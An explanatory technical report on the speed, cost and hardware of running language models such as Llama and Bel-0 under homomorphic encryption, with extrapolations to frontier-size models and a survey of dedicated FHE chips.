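In a January 2026 paper, Park and colleagues at CryptoLab, a Korean company, and Seoul National University ran Llama 2 7B on up to 4,096 input tokens but encrypted only the last 128, about 3% of the text. The server processes the first part in plaintext and builds an ordinary KV cache. Everything from the first encrypted token onwards is encrypted, including the answer. Multiplying an encrypted query by a plaintext key from the cache takes much less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts, which makes such a long context possible.

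Park and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with the example of a user looking for a tea house in Taipei. The user encrypts only the message about where they will be that afternoon and leaves the rest of the conversation readable. This works when the sensitive part is short and comes last. It would be little help to a hospital that wants a summary of a patient's history, because the history is most of the prompt.

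The January version took 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds to generate each output token on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. The March 2026 slides list 15 seconds and 1 second on eight RTX 5090s. The newer card reads its memory only about 1.8 times as fast, so better software must account for much of the 33-fold gain in decoding speed. A shorter readable context may also have helped, since the slides list only the 128 encrypted tokens. The model is labeled Llama 3 8B on one slide but Llama 2 7B in the title, and the listed vocabulary of 32,000 tokens matches Llama 2.

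| Run | GPUs | Prompt tokens | Encrypted | Reading the prompt | Each output token | GPU-seconds per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOAI | 1 A100 | 8 | All | 225 s | – | – |
| Cerium | 8 H100s | 128 | All | 295 s | – | – |
| Cerium | 8 B200s | 128 | All | 134 s | – | – |
| Themis | 1 H100 | 128 | All | 366 s | – | – |
| Cachemir | 1 A100 | 64 | All | About 1.5 hours | 97 s | 97 |
| CryptoLab, January 2026 | 8 RTX 4090s | Up to 4,096 | Last 128 | 85 s | 33 s | 264 |
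| CryptoLab, March 2026 | 8 RTX 5090s | 128, plus any readable text | 128 | 15 s | 1 s | 8 |
| Bel-0, November 2026 | 8 B200s | Up to 128 | All | Under 5 s | 0.59 s | 4.7 |

The last column multiplies the time per token by the number of cards. It ignores differences between the cards, which are large.

### Bel-0

Bel-0 encrypts the prompt on the user's device and runs all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on the ciphertext. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system uses CKKS at a 128-bit security level and keeps the model's original weights. The server also chooses each token under encryption, so it doesn't need the user's help while generating the answer.

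In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, the company's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), says that Bel-0 generates "about two tokens per second" and produces the first token within five seconds. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens per second. At that rate, a 100-token answer takes about a minute, compared with less than a second in plaintext.

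Bel-0 accepts a prompt of at most 128 tokens, or about 96 words, and the prompt and answer together can't exceed 513 tokens. Belfort chose these limits to keep the prompt and the cache compact. A longer text would have to be split across several ciphertexts, which would require new precision settings and a new version of attention that works across them. The limits also prevent Bel-0 from using earlier questions, because the conversation so far would count as part of the prompt.

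De Poorter recommends Bel-0 for summarizing and classifying documents, but its 96-word limit leaves little to summarize. A patient's history wouldn't fit, nor would most contracts or long emails. Sorting short messages into categories is more realistic. If each message takes five seconds to read and needs a five-token answer, the system could sort about 4,500 in a ten-hour night.

The preview also doesn't keep anything secret from Belfort. On the demo page, Belfort invites visitors to "try a sensitive question", suggests lab results and family history as topics, and promises that "only you can read the answer", but it also warns them not to submit real sensitive data. The promise doesn't hold because all users share one secret key and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who gets hold of a ciphertext can decrypt it, including Belfort, which runs the server.

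This is a shortcut for the demo, and testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. But for each secret key, the server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys, the helper keys for multiplication, rotation and bootstrapping. Each user would have to upload these once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second. Llama 3.1 8B is 16 GB, so a user could download the model in about a third of that time.

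Ordinary traffic is small by comparison. A request adds about 0.5 MB, or 1.4 MB if the server streams a 100-token answer, whereas a Themis client might have to upload hundreds of megabytes. Belfort's client probably encrypts something more compact than embeddings, such as the tokens' positions in the vocabulary, because the embeddings of 128 tokens contain 524,288 numbers and half a megabyte would leave only one byte for each.

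Even with individual keys, the server would still see when each request arrives, how large it is and which network address it came from. As with Themis, the user also has no proof that the server ran the right model.

### Twenty times faster than what?

De Poorter says that Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. That holds against Cerium, which took 134 seconds to process a prompt on the same eight B200s, 27 times as long as Bel-0 takes to start answering. It also holds against the system in CryptoLab's January paper, which took 33 seconds per output token, 56 times as long as Bel-0.

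CryptoLab's March slides contradict Belfort's claim. Bel-0 reads a prompt about three times as fast as the version in those slides and writes 1.7 times as fast, but it runs on much more expensive hardware. Belfort could fairly object that CryptoLab is a company, that its slides describe a slightly smaller model, and that nobody outside could try it. However, several of the researchers work at a university, and Belfort's announcement came eight months after the slides.

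Belfort's other claim, to be the first to exceed one token per second, is only technically true. CryptoLab reported one second between tokens, which is exactly one token per second. That figure looks rounded, so CryptoLab's true speed could be slower or faster.

CryptoLab's version may even be cheaper. It uses 8 GPU-seconds per token on RTX 5090s, while Bel-0 uses 4.7 on B200s, so CryptoLab's tokens cost less if an RTX 5090 rents for under 59% of the price of a B200. It almost certainly does, because the RTX 5090 is a consumer card.

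An April 2026 preprint reports a much higher speed than either, up to 80 tokens per second for a Llama 3 model with homomorphic encryption on an Intel i9 desktop processor. But only some of the model's layers run under encryption, and the rest run on unencrypted values. If the server runs those layers, its operator can see values computed from the prompt and may be able to reconstruct much of the text. Running them on the user's machine instead would require keeping a good part of the model there.

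The preprint's speed also shows that it can't be performing the same task as Bel-0. A desktop i9 reads roughly 90 GB per second from memory. A model has to read all its weights for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits could write fewer than six tokens per second on that processor, even without encryption. The preprint must use a much smaller or heavily compressed model, or count tokens differently.

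### What a token from Bel-0 costs

Eight GPUs produce 1.7 tokens per second, or 6,120 per hour, so a million tokens take about 1,307 GPU-hours. Published prices for a B200 range from $3.68 to $9.52 per hour, so a million tokens cost between about $4,800 and $12,400.

Belfort expects a much lower cost per token from serving several users on one B200. It estimates 2,800 tokens per dollar, or $357 per million tokens, and plans to offer this in 2027.

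| | Dollars per million output tokens | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext, full batch on an H100 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Bel-0 as projected for several users | 357 | 4,300 |
| Bel-0 today, B200 at $3.68 per hour | 4,810 | 58,000 |
| Bel-0 today, B200 at $9.52 per hour | 12,440 | 150,000 |

Generating a 100-token answer to one question takes the eight cards about 64 seconds and costs between 52 cents and $1.35. For comparison, SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts a plaintext model almost nine times larger at 7 cents per million tokens on a B200. That figure uses the owner's hardware costs rather than rental prices and also counts prompt tokens, but these differences matter little when the cost per token differs by a factor of tens of thousands.

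Bel-0 currently produces about 210 tokens per dollar at the lower rental price and 80 at the higher one. To reach the projected 2,800, Belfort would need to improve on that by a factor of 13 to 35.

Some of this is plausible. The weights aren't encrypted, so the server can encode them once and use them for every user, whatever their key. Spreading one request over eight cards also wastes time while the cards exchange data. But users with different keys can't share slots in a ciphertext, so the server still has to do the encrypted arithmetic separately for each of them. A B200 also has only about 180 GB of memory, which four users' evaluation keys would fill before the server had loaded any weights. Belfort would have to shrink the keys, move them in and out of memory, or limit sharing to users who trust each other with a common key, such as the staff of one company.

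Belfort also plans larger models, of 27 and 70 billion parameters, and a dedicated chip.

### Why the gap can be 74 or 94,000

In *SoK*, published in May 2026, Al Badawi, Alexandru and two colleagues at Duality Technologies, a company that develops homomorphic encryption software, surveyed 20 systems that run language models under CKKS. Only four ran a standard model without retraining or changing it and also encrypted the whole prompt. CryptoLab's January version would not qualify, because it does not encrypt the whole prompt. The researchers put the runtime of encrypted inference at roughly 10,000 times that of plaintext inference, and call it impractical for many uses in which a person waits for the answer. Lim and colleagues, in their 2026 tutorial, similarly describe existing systems as "far from practical deployment".

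Bel-0 looks far better than that. It takes 0.59 seconds per token, only 74 times the 8 milliseconds that an H100 takes per token for a single user in plaintext.

Part of the difference is due to progress. By the same measure, Cachemir is about 12,000 times slower than plaintext and CryptoLab's January version is about 4,100 times slower, so four orders of magnitude was a reasonable summary of the published papers. CryptoLab's March slides had already reported a slowdown of only 125 times.

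The rest comes from GPU count and batching, which the factor of 74 doesn't include. That factor compares eight B200s with one H100, so the difference in GPU time is at least eight times larger. In a full plaintext batch, a B200 produces about 20,050 tokens per second, 160 times the single user's 125. Multiplying 74 by 8 and by 160 gives roughly 94,000, which is Bel-0's overhead factor when plaintext runs on the same B200s at the same rental price.

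For Bel-0, the gap is about two orders of magnitude in waiting time and nearly five in computing cost. More GPUs can shorten the wait, as Belfort's eight cards do, but they don't make each token cheaper. Lowering the cost per token requires reducing the work in the encrypted computation or running it on hardware that does the same work for less money.

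## What homomorphic encryption would cost at frontier size

Nobody appears to have published an encrypted run of a frontier model. The largest model in the runs described so far has 8 billion weights, and Belfort concedes that this model, Llama 3.1 8B, "falls far short of today's frontier models" in reasoning and knowledge. Anthropic says in a footnote to a 2025 paper on confidential inference that homomorphic encryption is not yet mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale. The price for a frontier model therefore has to be extrapolated, and most models that run comfortably under encryption today are far smaller than Llama.

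### What runs well today

In August 2026, Google presented HEIR, an open-source compiler that converts a trained model into a program for encrypted inputs. In *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, Kun (2026) lists four examples: a detector for credit card fraud, a monitor for network attacks, a recommendation model, and a detector for spoken trigger words.

The fraud detector has only about 19,000 weights. In a companion post, Kun (2026), HEIR's lead engineer, reports that the detector takes 2 seconds per transaction on one CPU thread, compared with half a millisecond in plaintext. That is 4,000 times slower, even though the input fits into one ciphertext and the model needs no bootstrapping. The network monitor takes 30 seconds, the recommendation model 5 minutes and the trigger-word detector 20 minutes. Running the recommendation model on a GPU similar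 to an H100 cuts its time to about half a second, which is still 50 times as long as a CPU takes in plaintext.

Kun thinks homomorphic encryption suits a task if a typical model from around 2020 can do it, both sides have something important to hide, few people use the service at once, and the server never needs to see the result. For example, a manufacturer could diagnose a customer's factory machines without learning how much the factory produces. Businesses that want one joint report a month may not mind if it takes a week to compute.

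The limit on users comes from the helper keys. HEIR's largest examples need about 40 GiB of them per user, so a service with a million users would have to store 43 petabytes. At Kun's price of $500 per 20 TB drive, that would cost about $1.1 million. (Kun's own estimate is $250,000, but the 512 drives it assumes would hold only about 10 GiB per user.)

Kun considers models with billions of parameters "out of reach for practical applications", and that complaint still stands. Kun also knew of no system that could generate text without sending every token back to the user for decryption, but the post predates Bel-0 by three months and this complaint is now out of date.

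### Scaling Bel-0 up to 501 billion weights

The leading labs don't publish the sizes of their best models, so this estimate uses Beam as a stand-in because its weights are open. The American company Reflection AI released it in October 2026. According to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Beam has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. It trails the best Chinese open models on a test of command-line tasks, so a frontier model may well be larger.

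Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router scores them for each token. The model runs only the highest-scoring experts, so in plaintext Beam does about three times as much work per token as Llama 3.1 8B, although it has 63 times as many weights.

Under encryption, the router's scores are ciphertexts too. The server can compute an encrypted marker for each expert, which is 0 if the token doesn't need that expert, but can't read the markers. It has to run every expert, multiply each result by its marker and add the products, so the experts a token doesn't need take just as long to compute as the others.

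Bel-0 takes 0.59 seconds per token for 8 billion weights. If the time grows in proportion to the weights the server has to use, Beam would need

**0.59 seconds × 501 / 8 ≈ 37 seconds per token**

on the same eight B200s. A 50,000-token answer, most of which might be the reasoning a model writes before its final reply, would take three weeks. Renting the cards for that long would cost between $15,000 and $39,000. For comparison, hosting companies charge $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is larger than Beam, so the same number of tokens would cost 21 cents in plaintext.

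The overhead factor also increases at frontier size. Running Bel-0 under encryption costs at least 58,000 times as much per token as running it in plaintext. For Beam, the plaintext server uses 23 billion weights per token, while the encrypted server uses all 501 billion. If plaintext cost is proportional to the number of weights used, this multiplies the overhead by another 22, to about 1.3 million.

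Shortening answers would save more time under encryption than it does in plaintext. Reflection penalized Beam during training for using unnecessary tokens, and Marshall illustrates the benefit with two imaginary models that fix the same bug, one in 30,000 tokens and the other in 10,000. At 37 seconds per token, the first would take about 13 days and the second about four.

### Why 37 seconds could be wrong

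The calculation assumes that Beam fits on Bel-0's hardware, which it probably doesn't. Beam's weights take up 1 TB at 16 bits each, and eight B200s have about 1.4 TB of memory. But encoding the weights for CKKS takes at least 16 bytes per weight, or at least 8 TB in total. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, working with the much smaller Llama 3 8B, already describe terabyte-scale memory needs for encrypted language models. The server would need many more cards, or it would have to encode weights during the run, as Themis does, which would slow it down.

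It also ignores the length of the answer. Bel-0 handles at most 513 tokens, and a 50,000-token answer is about a hundred times that. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention for one new token at that length takes about 13 billion multiplications, more than the 8 billion for the weights. Both numbers in each attention multiplication are encrypted, which makes it much slower. With Cachemir's layout, the encrypted KV cache would grow to about 830 GB. Beam's attention may need more or less computation than Llama's, but it will still add to the total.

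But only part of the time grows with the number of weights. Bootstrapping took 59% of Cachemir's time per layer, and the number of bootstraps depends mainly on how many layers the model has and how many values it computes in each. If Bel-0 spends the same share of its time on bootstrapping, and that time didn't grow at all, Beam would take about 15 seconds per token and finish in nine days. The actual time would be longer, because every expert produces intermediate values and some of those would need bootstrapping.

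Belfort also expects to cut the cost per token by letting several users share a card. Sharing could make Beam an order of magnitude cheaper, but it wouldn't make responses any faster.

### Letting the server skip experts

The simplest way to recover the factor of 22 is to reveal the routing. The user's computer could decrypt the router's scores and tell the server which experts to run. Beam would then run at about 1.7 seconds per token, nearly as fast as much smaller models, and the 50,000-token answer would be ready in a day. The extra messages in every layer would add some delay.

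The routing probably reveals the text. A router that picks 8 of 128 experts has more than a trillion possible choices in each layer, and a model has dozens of layers. Because the server has the weights, it can run the model in plaintext on every possible first token, keep the ones routed to the experts it saw, and repeat for the second token. With a vocabulary as large as Llama's, this takes about 128,000 trials per token, which would cost around 3 cents at plaintext prices. Encryption errors would change a few of the choices, but the overall pattern should still identify the right token.

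Balanced routing hides which experts each token uses by giving every expert the same amount of work. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens reaches a layer with 128 experts, and each token needs eight of them. An expert then gets about 63 tokens on average. The program reserves 125 places per expert, fills the empty ones with dummy tokens and drops any tokens that don't fit, which can make the answers worse. The server's work follows the same pattern for every prompt and is an eighth of what it would take to send all 1,000 tokens through every expert. CryptoMoE, a system from 2025, uses a similar method, but it relies on MPC to move tokens without revealing their contents or destinations.

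Balancing helps the server process a prompt, but it doesn't help much with generating an answer. With only one new token at a time, there is nothing to balance, because each expert must process either that token or a dummy. For long answers, the server therefore still has to run all 501 billion weights for each new token.

This makes dense models, which use all their weights for every token, more attractive than in plaintext. Developers build mixture-of-experts models to get the quality of a large model with the computation of a small one, but encryption removes that saving. Belfort's next models are supposed to have 27 and 70 billion parameters. The table applies the same scaling to dense models of those sizes, on eight B200s at $3.68 per hour each.

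| Model | Weights used per token | Seconds per token | 50,000-token answer | Cost of the answer | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, all experts run | 501 billion | 37 | 21 days | $15,000 | Lengths and timing |
| Beam, routing revealed | 23 billion | 1.7 | 1 day | $690 | Probably the text |
| Muse Spark Open, all experts run | 816 billion | 60 | 35 days | $25,000 | Lengths and timing |
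| Dense model, 70 billion | 70 billion | 5.1 | 3 days | $2,100 | Lengths and timing |
| Dense model, 27 billion | 27 billion | 2.0 | 28 hours | $810 | Lengths and timing |

### Adding more GPUs

Since a server can run all the experts in a layer at the same time, a company that wanted faster results could rent hundreds of cards instead of eight. The speedup depends on how well encrypted programs can be split across cards.

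*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that decides how to split an encrypted program among GPUs. It measures how long each operation and transfer takes on the machine, simulates different ways of dividing the work and picks the fastest. The team tested it on their own version of CryptoLab's method for reading 128 encrypted tokens with Llama 3 8B. One H100 took 94.5 seconds, about a quarter of Themis' time, and eight took 25.3 seconds. Using eight GPUs therefore cut the wait by a factor of 3.7 but more than doubled the total GPU time, from 94.5 to 202 seconds. The other GPUs they tried, both data-centre cards and cards with four-digit prices, gave similar results.

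Bootstrapping is particularly hard to split across GPUs. CKKS programs store each huge coefficient as a set of remainders modulo dozens of smaller primes. Different GPUs can add and multiply different remainders independently, but bootstrapping repeatedly combines the remainders, which requires the GPUs to exchange data. One bootstrap takes 18.8 milliseconds on a single H100 and 11.5 on eight. On RTX 4090s, which have slower connections, the compiler left the whole bootstrap on one card because splitting it would not have made it faster.

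A program can bootstrap several ciphertexts at once by sending each to a different card. But softmax and the normalization steps need several bootstraps in a row, and every layer has to wait for the one before it. Bel-0 already takes only about 18 milliseconds for each of its 32 layers. If Beam had twice as many layers and each took at least as long, a token would take at least 1.2 seconds on any number of GPUs. At that speed, the 50,000-token answer would take 16 hours instead of three weeks. This would require about 250 cards at the same total cost if the work divided perfectly, or roughly 500 cards at about twice the cost if the cards were only about half as efficient, as in TurboFHE's tests with eight GPUs.

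### Long documents

Long prompts are a separate problem because attention compares every token with the ones before it, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Park and colleagues avoid this by leaving most of the text unencrypted, which doesn't help if the whole document is secret.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, replace attention altogether. They use Mamba-2, a state-space model, which doesn't look back at earlier tokens but keeps a running state of fixed size. Each token updates the state by

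**new state = a × old state + s**

where a and s depend on the token. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square.

Applying the updates one at a time under encryption would take 2,048 multiplications in a row for a 2,048-token document, far more than a ciphertext can undergo without bootstrapping. But the server can merge two updates into one before it has the state. If one update multiplies the state by 0.5 and adds 3, and the next multiplies it by 0.2 and adds 1, the merged update multiplies it by 0.1 and adds 1.6. A state of 10 becomes 2.6 either way. The server merges neighbouring updates, then merges the results, and so on, so doubling the length of the text adds only a few more multiplications to the longest chain.

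Storing all the merged states for 2,048 tokens would take 59.2 GB, so FESC computes them in chunks and needs 12.8 GB. It processes the document with a 12-layer model in 77.3 minutes on one A100, or 36.0 minutes on four. Zhu and colleagues say that FESC on one card is faster than AEGIS, an earlier system that keeps full attention, on four cards.

That is still 2.3 seconds per token for a small model that produces a prediction about the document rather than a written answer. FESC also avoids bootstrapping by having the server and the user's computer jointly compute functions such as SiLU with MPC, so the user has to stay connected for the whole run. It needs a model with this architecture, fine-tuned for the approximations, so a developer couldn't apply it to Llama or any other existing model that relies on attention. If someone trained a frontier model this way, the fixed state would also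 help with long answers, because the server wouldn't have to store a growing KV cache.

### Searching and using tools

People increasingly use frontier models as agents that search the web, run programs and act on what they find. An encrypted agent can write a search query, but only as ciphertext, which a search engine can't read. The user's computer has to decrypt the query, run the search, encrypt the results and send them back to the model. The search engine still sees the query, and the user's computer has to be available whenever the agent uses a tool, possibly for weeks.

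Reading the results is also slow. Bel-0 takes up to 5 seconds to read 128 tokens. If that time is scaled up to Beam with all its experts running, reading a 5,000-token web page would take over three hours, not counting the extra attention computation. Even a public page would have to be encrypted, because sending it in readable form would show the server what the user was looking for.

A server could search its own collection of documents with an encrypted query. It would have to compare the query with every document, for the same reason that it has to run every expert: if it skipped one, it would know that the document wasn't relevant. Methods for private search exist, but *Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yaluhin, 2026) surveyed private search together with private inference and found no design that keeps the whole process confidential from query to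 answer. Private search in graphs of linked facts is the least developed part.

Some agents also need the server to act on their conclusions. Kun gives the simpler example of a fingerprint login. The server computes an encrypted "yes" or "no", but can't grant access without knowing which it is. It could ask the user to decrypt the result, but an impostor would report "yes". The user's computer would have to add a zero-knowledge proof that it decrypted the result correctly, which takes more time and is still difficult for CKKS.

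### If the encryption has to become stronger

All of these estimates use today's security settings. The lattices behind CKKS have a regular structure, which makes the computation fast but may also help an attacker. Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits this kind of structure.

CIRG reports that Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, so nothing has to change immediately. The panel expects the attack to improve in the near future, but leaves open whether improvements will make it easier to break the standards or "other practical structured-lattice systems", a description that fits CKKS.

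According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic said the results somewhat lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. A hospital that needs its records to stay secret for decades has more reason to worry than most users, because a server's operator could store ciphertexts now and try to decrypt them when a quantum computer becomes available.

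Cryptographers usually respond to a better attack by choosing larger parameters. For CKKS, that could mean doubling the ring to 131,072 coefficients while keeping the modulus the same. Each bootstrap would then take slightly more than twice as long. Multiplying by the weights would slow down less, because a larger ciphertext has room for more copies of the token and can process more diagonals at once. If time is split between these operations as it is in Cachemir, each token would take about 1.7 times as long. The helper keys would also double in size, from 45 GB to 90 GB per user for Bel-0.

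Larger rings would slow the computation and might add little protection against a quantum attacker. CIRG's main point about the new algorithm is that scaling up the standards would increase their quantum security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed, and the same may hold for CKKS.

The alternative is to use unstructured lattices. CIRG counts Anthropic's other results as meaningful evidence for the security of systems built on them. But CKKS gets much of its speed from the ring structure, which these systems give up. In CKKS, one random polynomial with 65,536 coefficients hides another polynomial of the same length, whereas in the simplest unstructured scheme with a key that long, the user needs 65,536 random numbers to hide a single number.

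## Chips built for homomorphic encryption

GPUs run homomorphic encryption far faster than CPUs, but they were designed for other work. Several groups have designed chips that run only homomorphic encryption. The fastest exist only in simulation. Intel has built a large one but has measured it only on basic operations, not on a language model.

### Where the time goes

Multiplying two CKKS polynomials term by term would take 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, multiplications for each of the dozens of primes in use. Programs avoid this with the number-theoretic transform (NTT), which converts a polynomial's coefficients into its values at fixed points. Multiplying two polynomials in this form takes only one multiplication per point. At x = 0, 1 and 2, for example, the polynomial 1 + 2x has the values 1, 3 and 5, and 3 + x has 3, 4 and 5. Multiplying these in pairs gives 3, 12 and 25, the values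 of the product, 3 + 7x + 2x².

Some steps, such as changing the set of primes, need the coefficients, so the server keeps converting between coefficients and NTT form. Each NTT takes 16 rounds of 32,768 multiplications, or about half a million. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) find in *WHET* that NTTs make up over half the arithmetic in key switching, the conversion with a helper key that follows every rotation and every multiplication of two ciphertexts.

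Moving data is an even bigger problem. With WHET's settings, a ciphertext takes up to 24 MiB and a helper key up to 60 MiB, even though the chip regenerates half of each key from a short random seed. In a simulation of an earlier design with some improvements, the NTT units were busy 25% of the time during bootstrapping, while the link to external memory was busy 93% of the time.

WHET is a design for a 190 mm² chip with 2,048 parallel lanes. Each lane has circuits for modular arithmetic, whereas a GPU needs several ordinary instructions for each modular operation. For an NTT, the chip arranges the coefficients in a 256 × 256 grid and transforms the rows, then the columns, with dedicated wiring to rearrange the data in between. Its eight NTT units together finish one transform every 32 nanoseconds. Its 184 MiB of memory takes up 38% of the chip's area, so that keys and ciphertexts can stay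 close to the arithmetic units. The compiler can schedule every memory access in advance, because an FHE program can't branch on data that the server can't read.

Kim and colleagues also changed the bootstrapping procedure to suit the chip. They split one of the procedure's large matrix products into seven steps instead of the usual four. This requires 16% more multiplications but cuts the time spent waiting for external memory by 77%, so a bootstrap takes 0.915 milliseconds instead of 1.18.

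### Simulated chips and the CPU baseline

Those times come from a simulator, and nobody has made the chip. Kim and colleagues compare WHET with one B200, a current GPU. The B200 takes 14.0 milliseconds for a bootstrap, 15 times as long as WHET. It takes 472 milliseconds to run ResNet-20, a small image classifier, about 12 times as long as WHET's 38.7 milliseconds. They didn't simulate a language model.

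*Cinnamon* (2025), a simulated design that spreads the work over several chips, does include one. It runs BERT under encryption in 1.67 seconds, compared with 17 hours on a CPU, a speedup of 36,600. But few people would run encrypted BERT on a CPU today. You and colleagues run BERT-Base in 15.0 seconds on one H100 and 4.94 seconds on eight, which changes the comparison:

- **Over the CPU:** 61,200 s / 1.67 s ≈ 36,600
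- **Over one H100:** 15.0 s / 1.67 s ≈ 9
- **Over eight H100s:** 4.94 s / 1.67 s ≈ 3

Most of the 36,600-fold speedup comes from the choice of baseline, since a single H100 is about 4,100 times faster than that CPU. The comparison is approximate because the programs arrange the encrypted data differently. But the September 2026 version of *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Across several workloads, eight B200s are on average 4.4 times slower than the eight-chip version of Cinnamon, and about as fast as CraterLake, an older simulated chip.

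### DPRIVE and Heracles

Much of the work on real chips began with DPRIVE, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA chose four teams in March 2021 and wanted them to cut FHE processing times from weeks to seconds, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA picks teams to bring homomorphic encryption to life* (2021). The program aimed to bring encrypted computation within a factor of ten of plaintext, according to *DPRIVE* (2023) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. That target was ambitious, because FHE requires roughly 100,000 times as much computation as plaintext, by the estimate in USC Viterbi's *TREBUCHET* (2023), which is about one of the DPRIVE projects.

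insideHPC's *Intel Developing ASIC Accelerator for DARPA ‘Holy Grail’ Cybersecurity Project* (2021) reports that Intel joined the program to build a chip that could run FHE up to 100,000 times faster than CPUs. Intel presented the chip, Heracles, in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that it ran seven FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon. The largest of these speedups is about one-eighteenth of the 100,000-fold target.

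It's unclear how much faster Heracles is than a GPU. At its peak, it performs about 9.8 trillion modular operations per second. An H100 can perform 33.5 trillion ordinary integer operations per second but needs several of them for each modular operation, so Heracles's advantage in raw arithmetic may be small. Its memory is probably slower than an H100's. It has two memory stacks, which supply about 1 TB per second in WHET's design, compared with 3.35 TB per second on the H100. Heracles could still be much faster if it keeps its arithmetic units busier, but we can't tell from Intel's comparison with a Xeon.

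Memory would also be a problem for language models. Heracles has 48 GB, and the helper keys for one Bel-0 user take up about 45 GB. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the encoded weights of Llama 3 8B would take up 112 TB. Their compiler reduces this to 982 GB by storing repeated patterns only once, but that would still need 21 Heracles cards.

Matsuoka and Sato (2026), in *YATA*, present another FHE chip, built for TFHE, a different encryption scheme from the one Heracles uses. They identify memory bandwidth as its main bottleneck and compress the bootstrapping key to reduce memory traffic.

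### Niobium and the roadmaps

Niobium, an American company, also came out of DPRIVE. It spun out of Galois, which received $15.3 million from DARPA for a chip project called BASALISC. In 2026 Niobium opened a private beta of an encrypted cloud service called the Fog, which runs on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that can be reconfigured after manufacture. The company says, without specifying a workload, that the FPGA is up to twice as fast as any GPU or other accelerator on the market. SecurityBrief US notes that nobody has independently verified this.

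One user's project, *fhe-llm-demo*, runs a very small language model on the Fog. The model has a vocabulary of 65 tokens and answers 20 memorized questions. It took 50 seconds on Niobium's machine to answer "milk" when asked what cows drink. Unlike Bel-0, the project also encrypts the weights. A hobby project probably isn't well optimized, so the 50 seconds aren't a good measure of the hardware, but the model is also tiny compared with the 8-billion-parameter models that run on GPUs.

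Niobium is developing a custom chip with the South Korean design company SEMIFIVE and Samsung's chip factories. SEMIFIVE (2026) values its contract at about $6.86 million and expects the chip to be one of the first commercially viable FHE accelerators. Belfort's plans are less detailed. De Poorter says the company will release Bel-1, a model designed for encrypted computing, in 2027 and then dedicated hardware, aiming to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029.

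| Hardware | Status | Workload | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinnamon | Simulated | BERT | 1.67 s | 17 hours on a CPU |
| WHET | Simulated | One bootstrap | 0.915 ms | 14.0 ms on one B200 |
| WHET | Simulated | ResNet-20, one image | 38.7 ms | 472 ms on one B200 |
| Heracles | Made and measured | Seven FHE operations | 1,074 to 5,547 times faster | 24-core Xeon |
| Niobium's FPGA | In private beta | Not specified | Up to 2 times faster | Any GPU or accelerator |
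| Niobium's custom chip | In development | – | – | – |
| Belfort's hardware | Planned | Encrypted AI | Cheaper by 2029 | Running models in-house |

### What a faster chip can't remove

*Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) calls FPGAs and custom chips "even more promising performance-wise" than GPUs. The main objection is that encryption increases the amount of data and the number of operations, and a chip can only make each operation more efficient.

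DPRIVE's factor of ten looks out of reach for language models with today's methods, however good the chip is, based on a rough count of the multiplications by the model's weights. In the layout that Themis and Cachemir use, a ciphertext has four coefficients for each number it holds, so multiplying one number by one weight takes four modular multiplications for every prime. With WHET's settings, a ciphertext needs about three primes to have even one multiplication left, which makes twelve modular multiplications where plaintext needs one multiplication. With all 47 primes, it takes 188. These multiplications also use 32-bit numbers, while plaintext models run on 16 or even 8 bits. The format that Park and colleagues use would roughly halve the count, but rotations and bootstrapping add more work.

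Plaintext inference is also a moving target. Jayashankar and colleagues timed the same 128-token Llama 3 8B prompt with and without encryption on single cards from three generations of GPU:

| GPU | Encrypted | Plaintext | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 555 s | 0.04 s | 14,000 |
| H100 | 370 s | 0.03 s | 12,000 |
| B200 | 241 s | 0.02 s | 12,000 |

The encrypted run became 2.3 times faster, but the plaintext run sped up almost as much. The plaintext times are heavily rounded, so the ratios are approximate, but there's little sign that newer GPUs alone close the gap between the two.

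Better GPU software narrows the gap with dedicated chips. On one H100, the program by You and colleagues takes about a quarter of Cerium's time. Cerium itself now needs 43 seconds on eight B200s, down from 134 in the first version of its paper, so Bel-0 is about nine times faster than Cerium at this stage rather than 27 times. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reports a 3.5- to 7.4-fold reduction in GPU time for a type of bootstrapping that also applies a function to the data.

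Some of these improvements would help dedicated chips too, but they also raise the level of performance that a new chip, which takes years to develop, would have to beat. Jayashankar and colleagues add that custom chips need advanced manufacturing and are expensive to produce, whereas anyone can rent a GPU.

Existing AI chips are another option. *Leveraging ASIC AI Chips for Homomorphic Encryption* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts FHE to them with a system called CROSS, which speeds up individual operations but doesn't run complete models. Chips designed for ordinary AI aren't necessarily good at FHE. In *AscendFHE* (2026), a bootstrap takes 189 milliseconds on Huawei's Ascend 910B3 and 24 milliseconds on an H100.

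### The overhead that would remain

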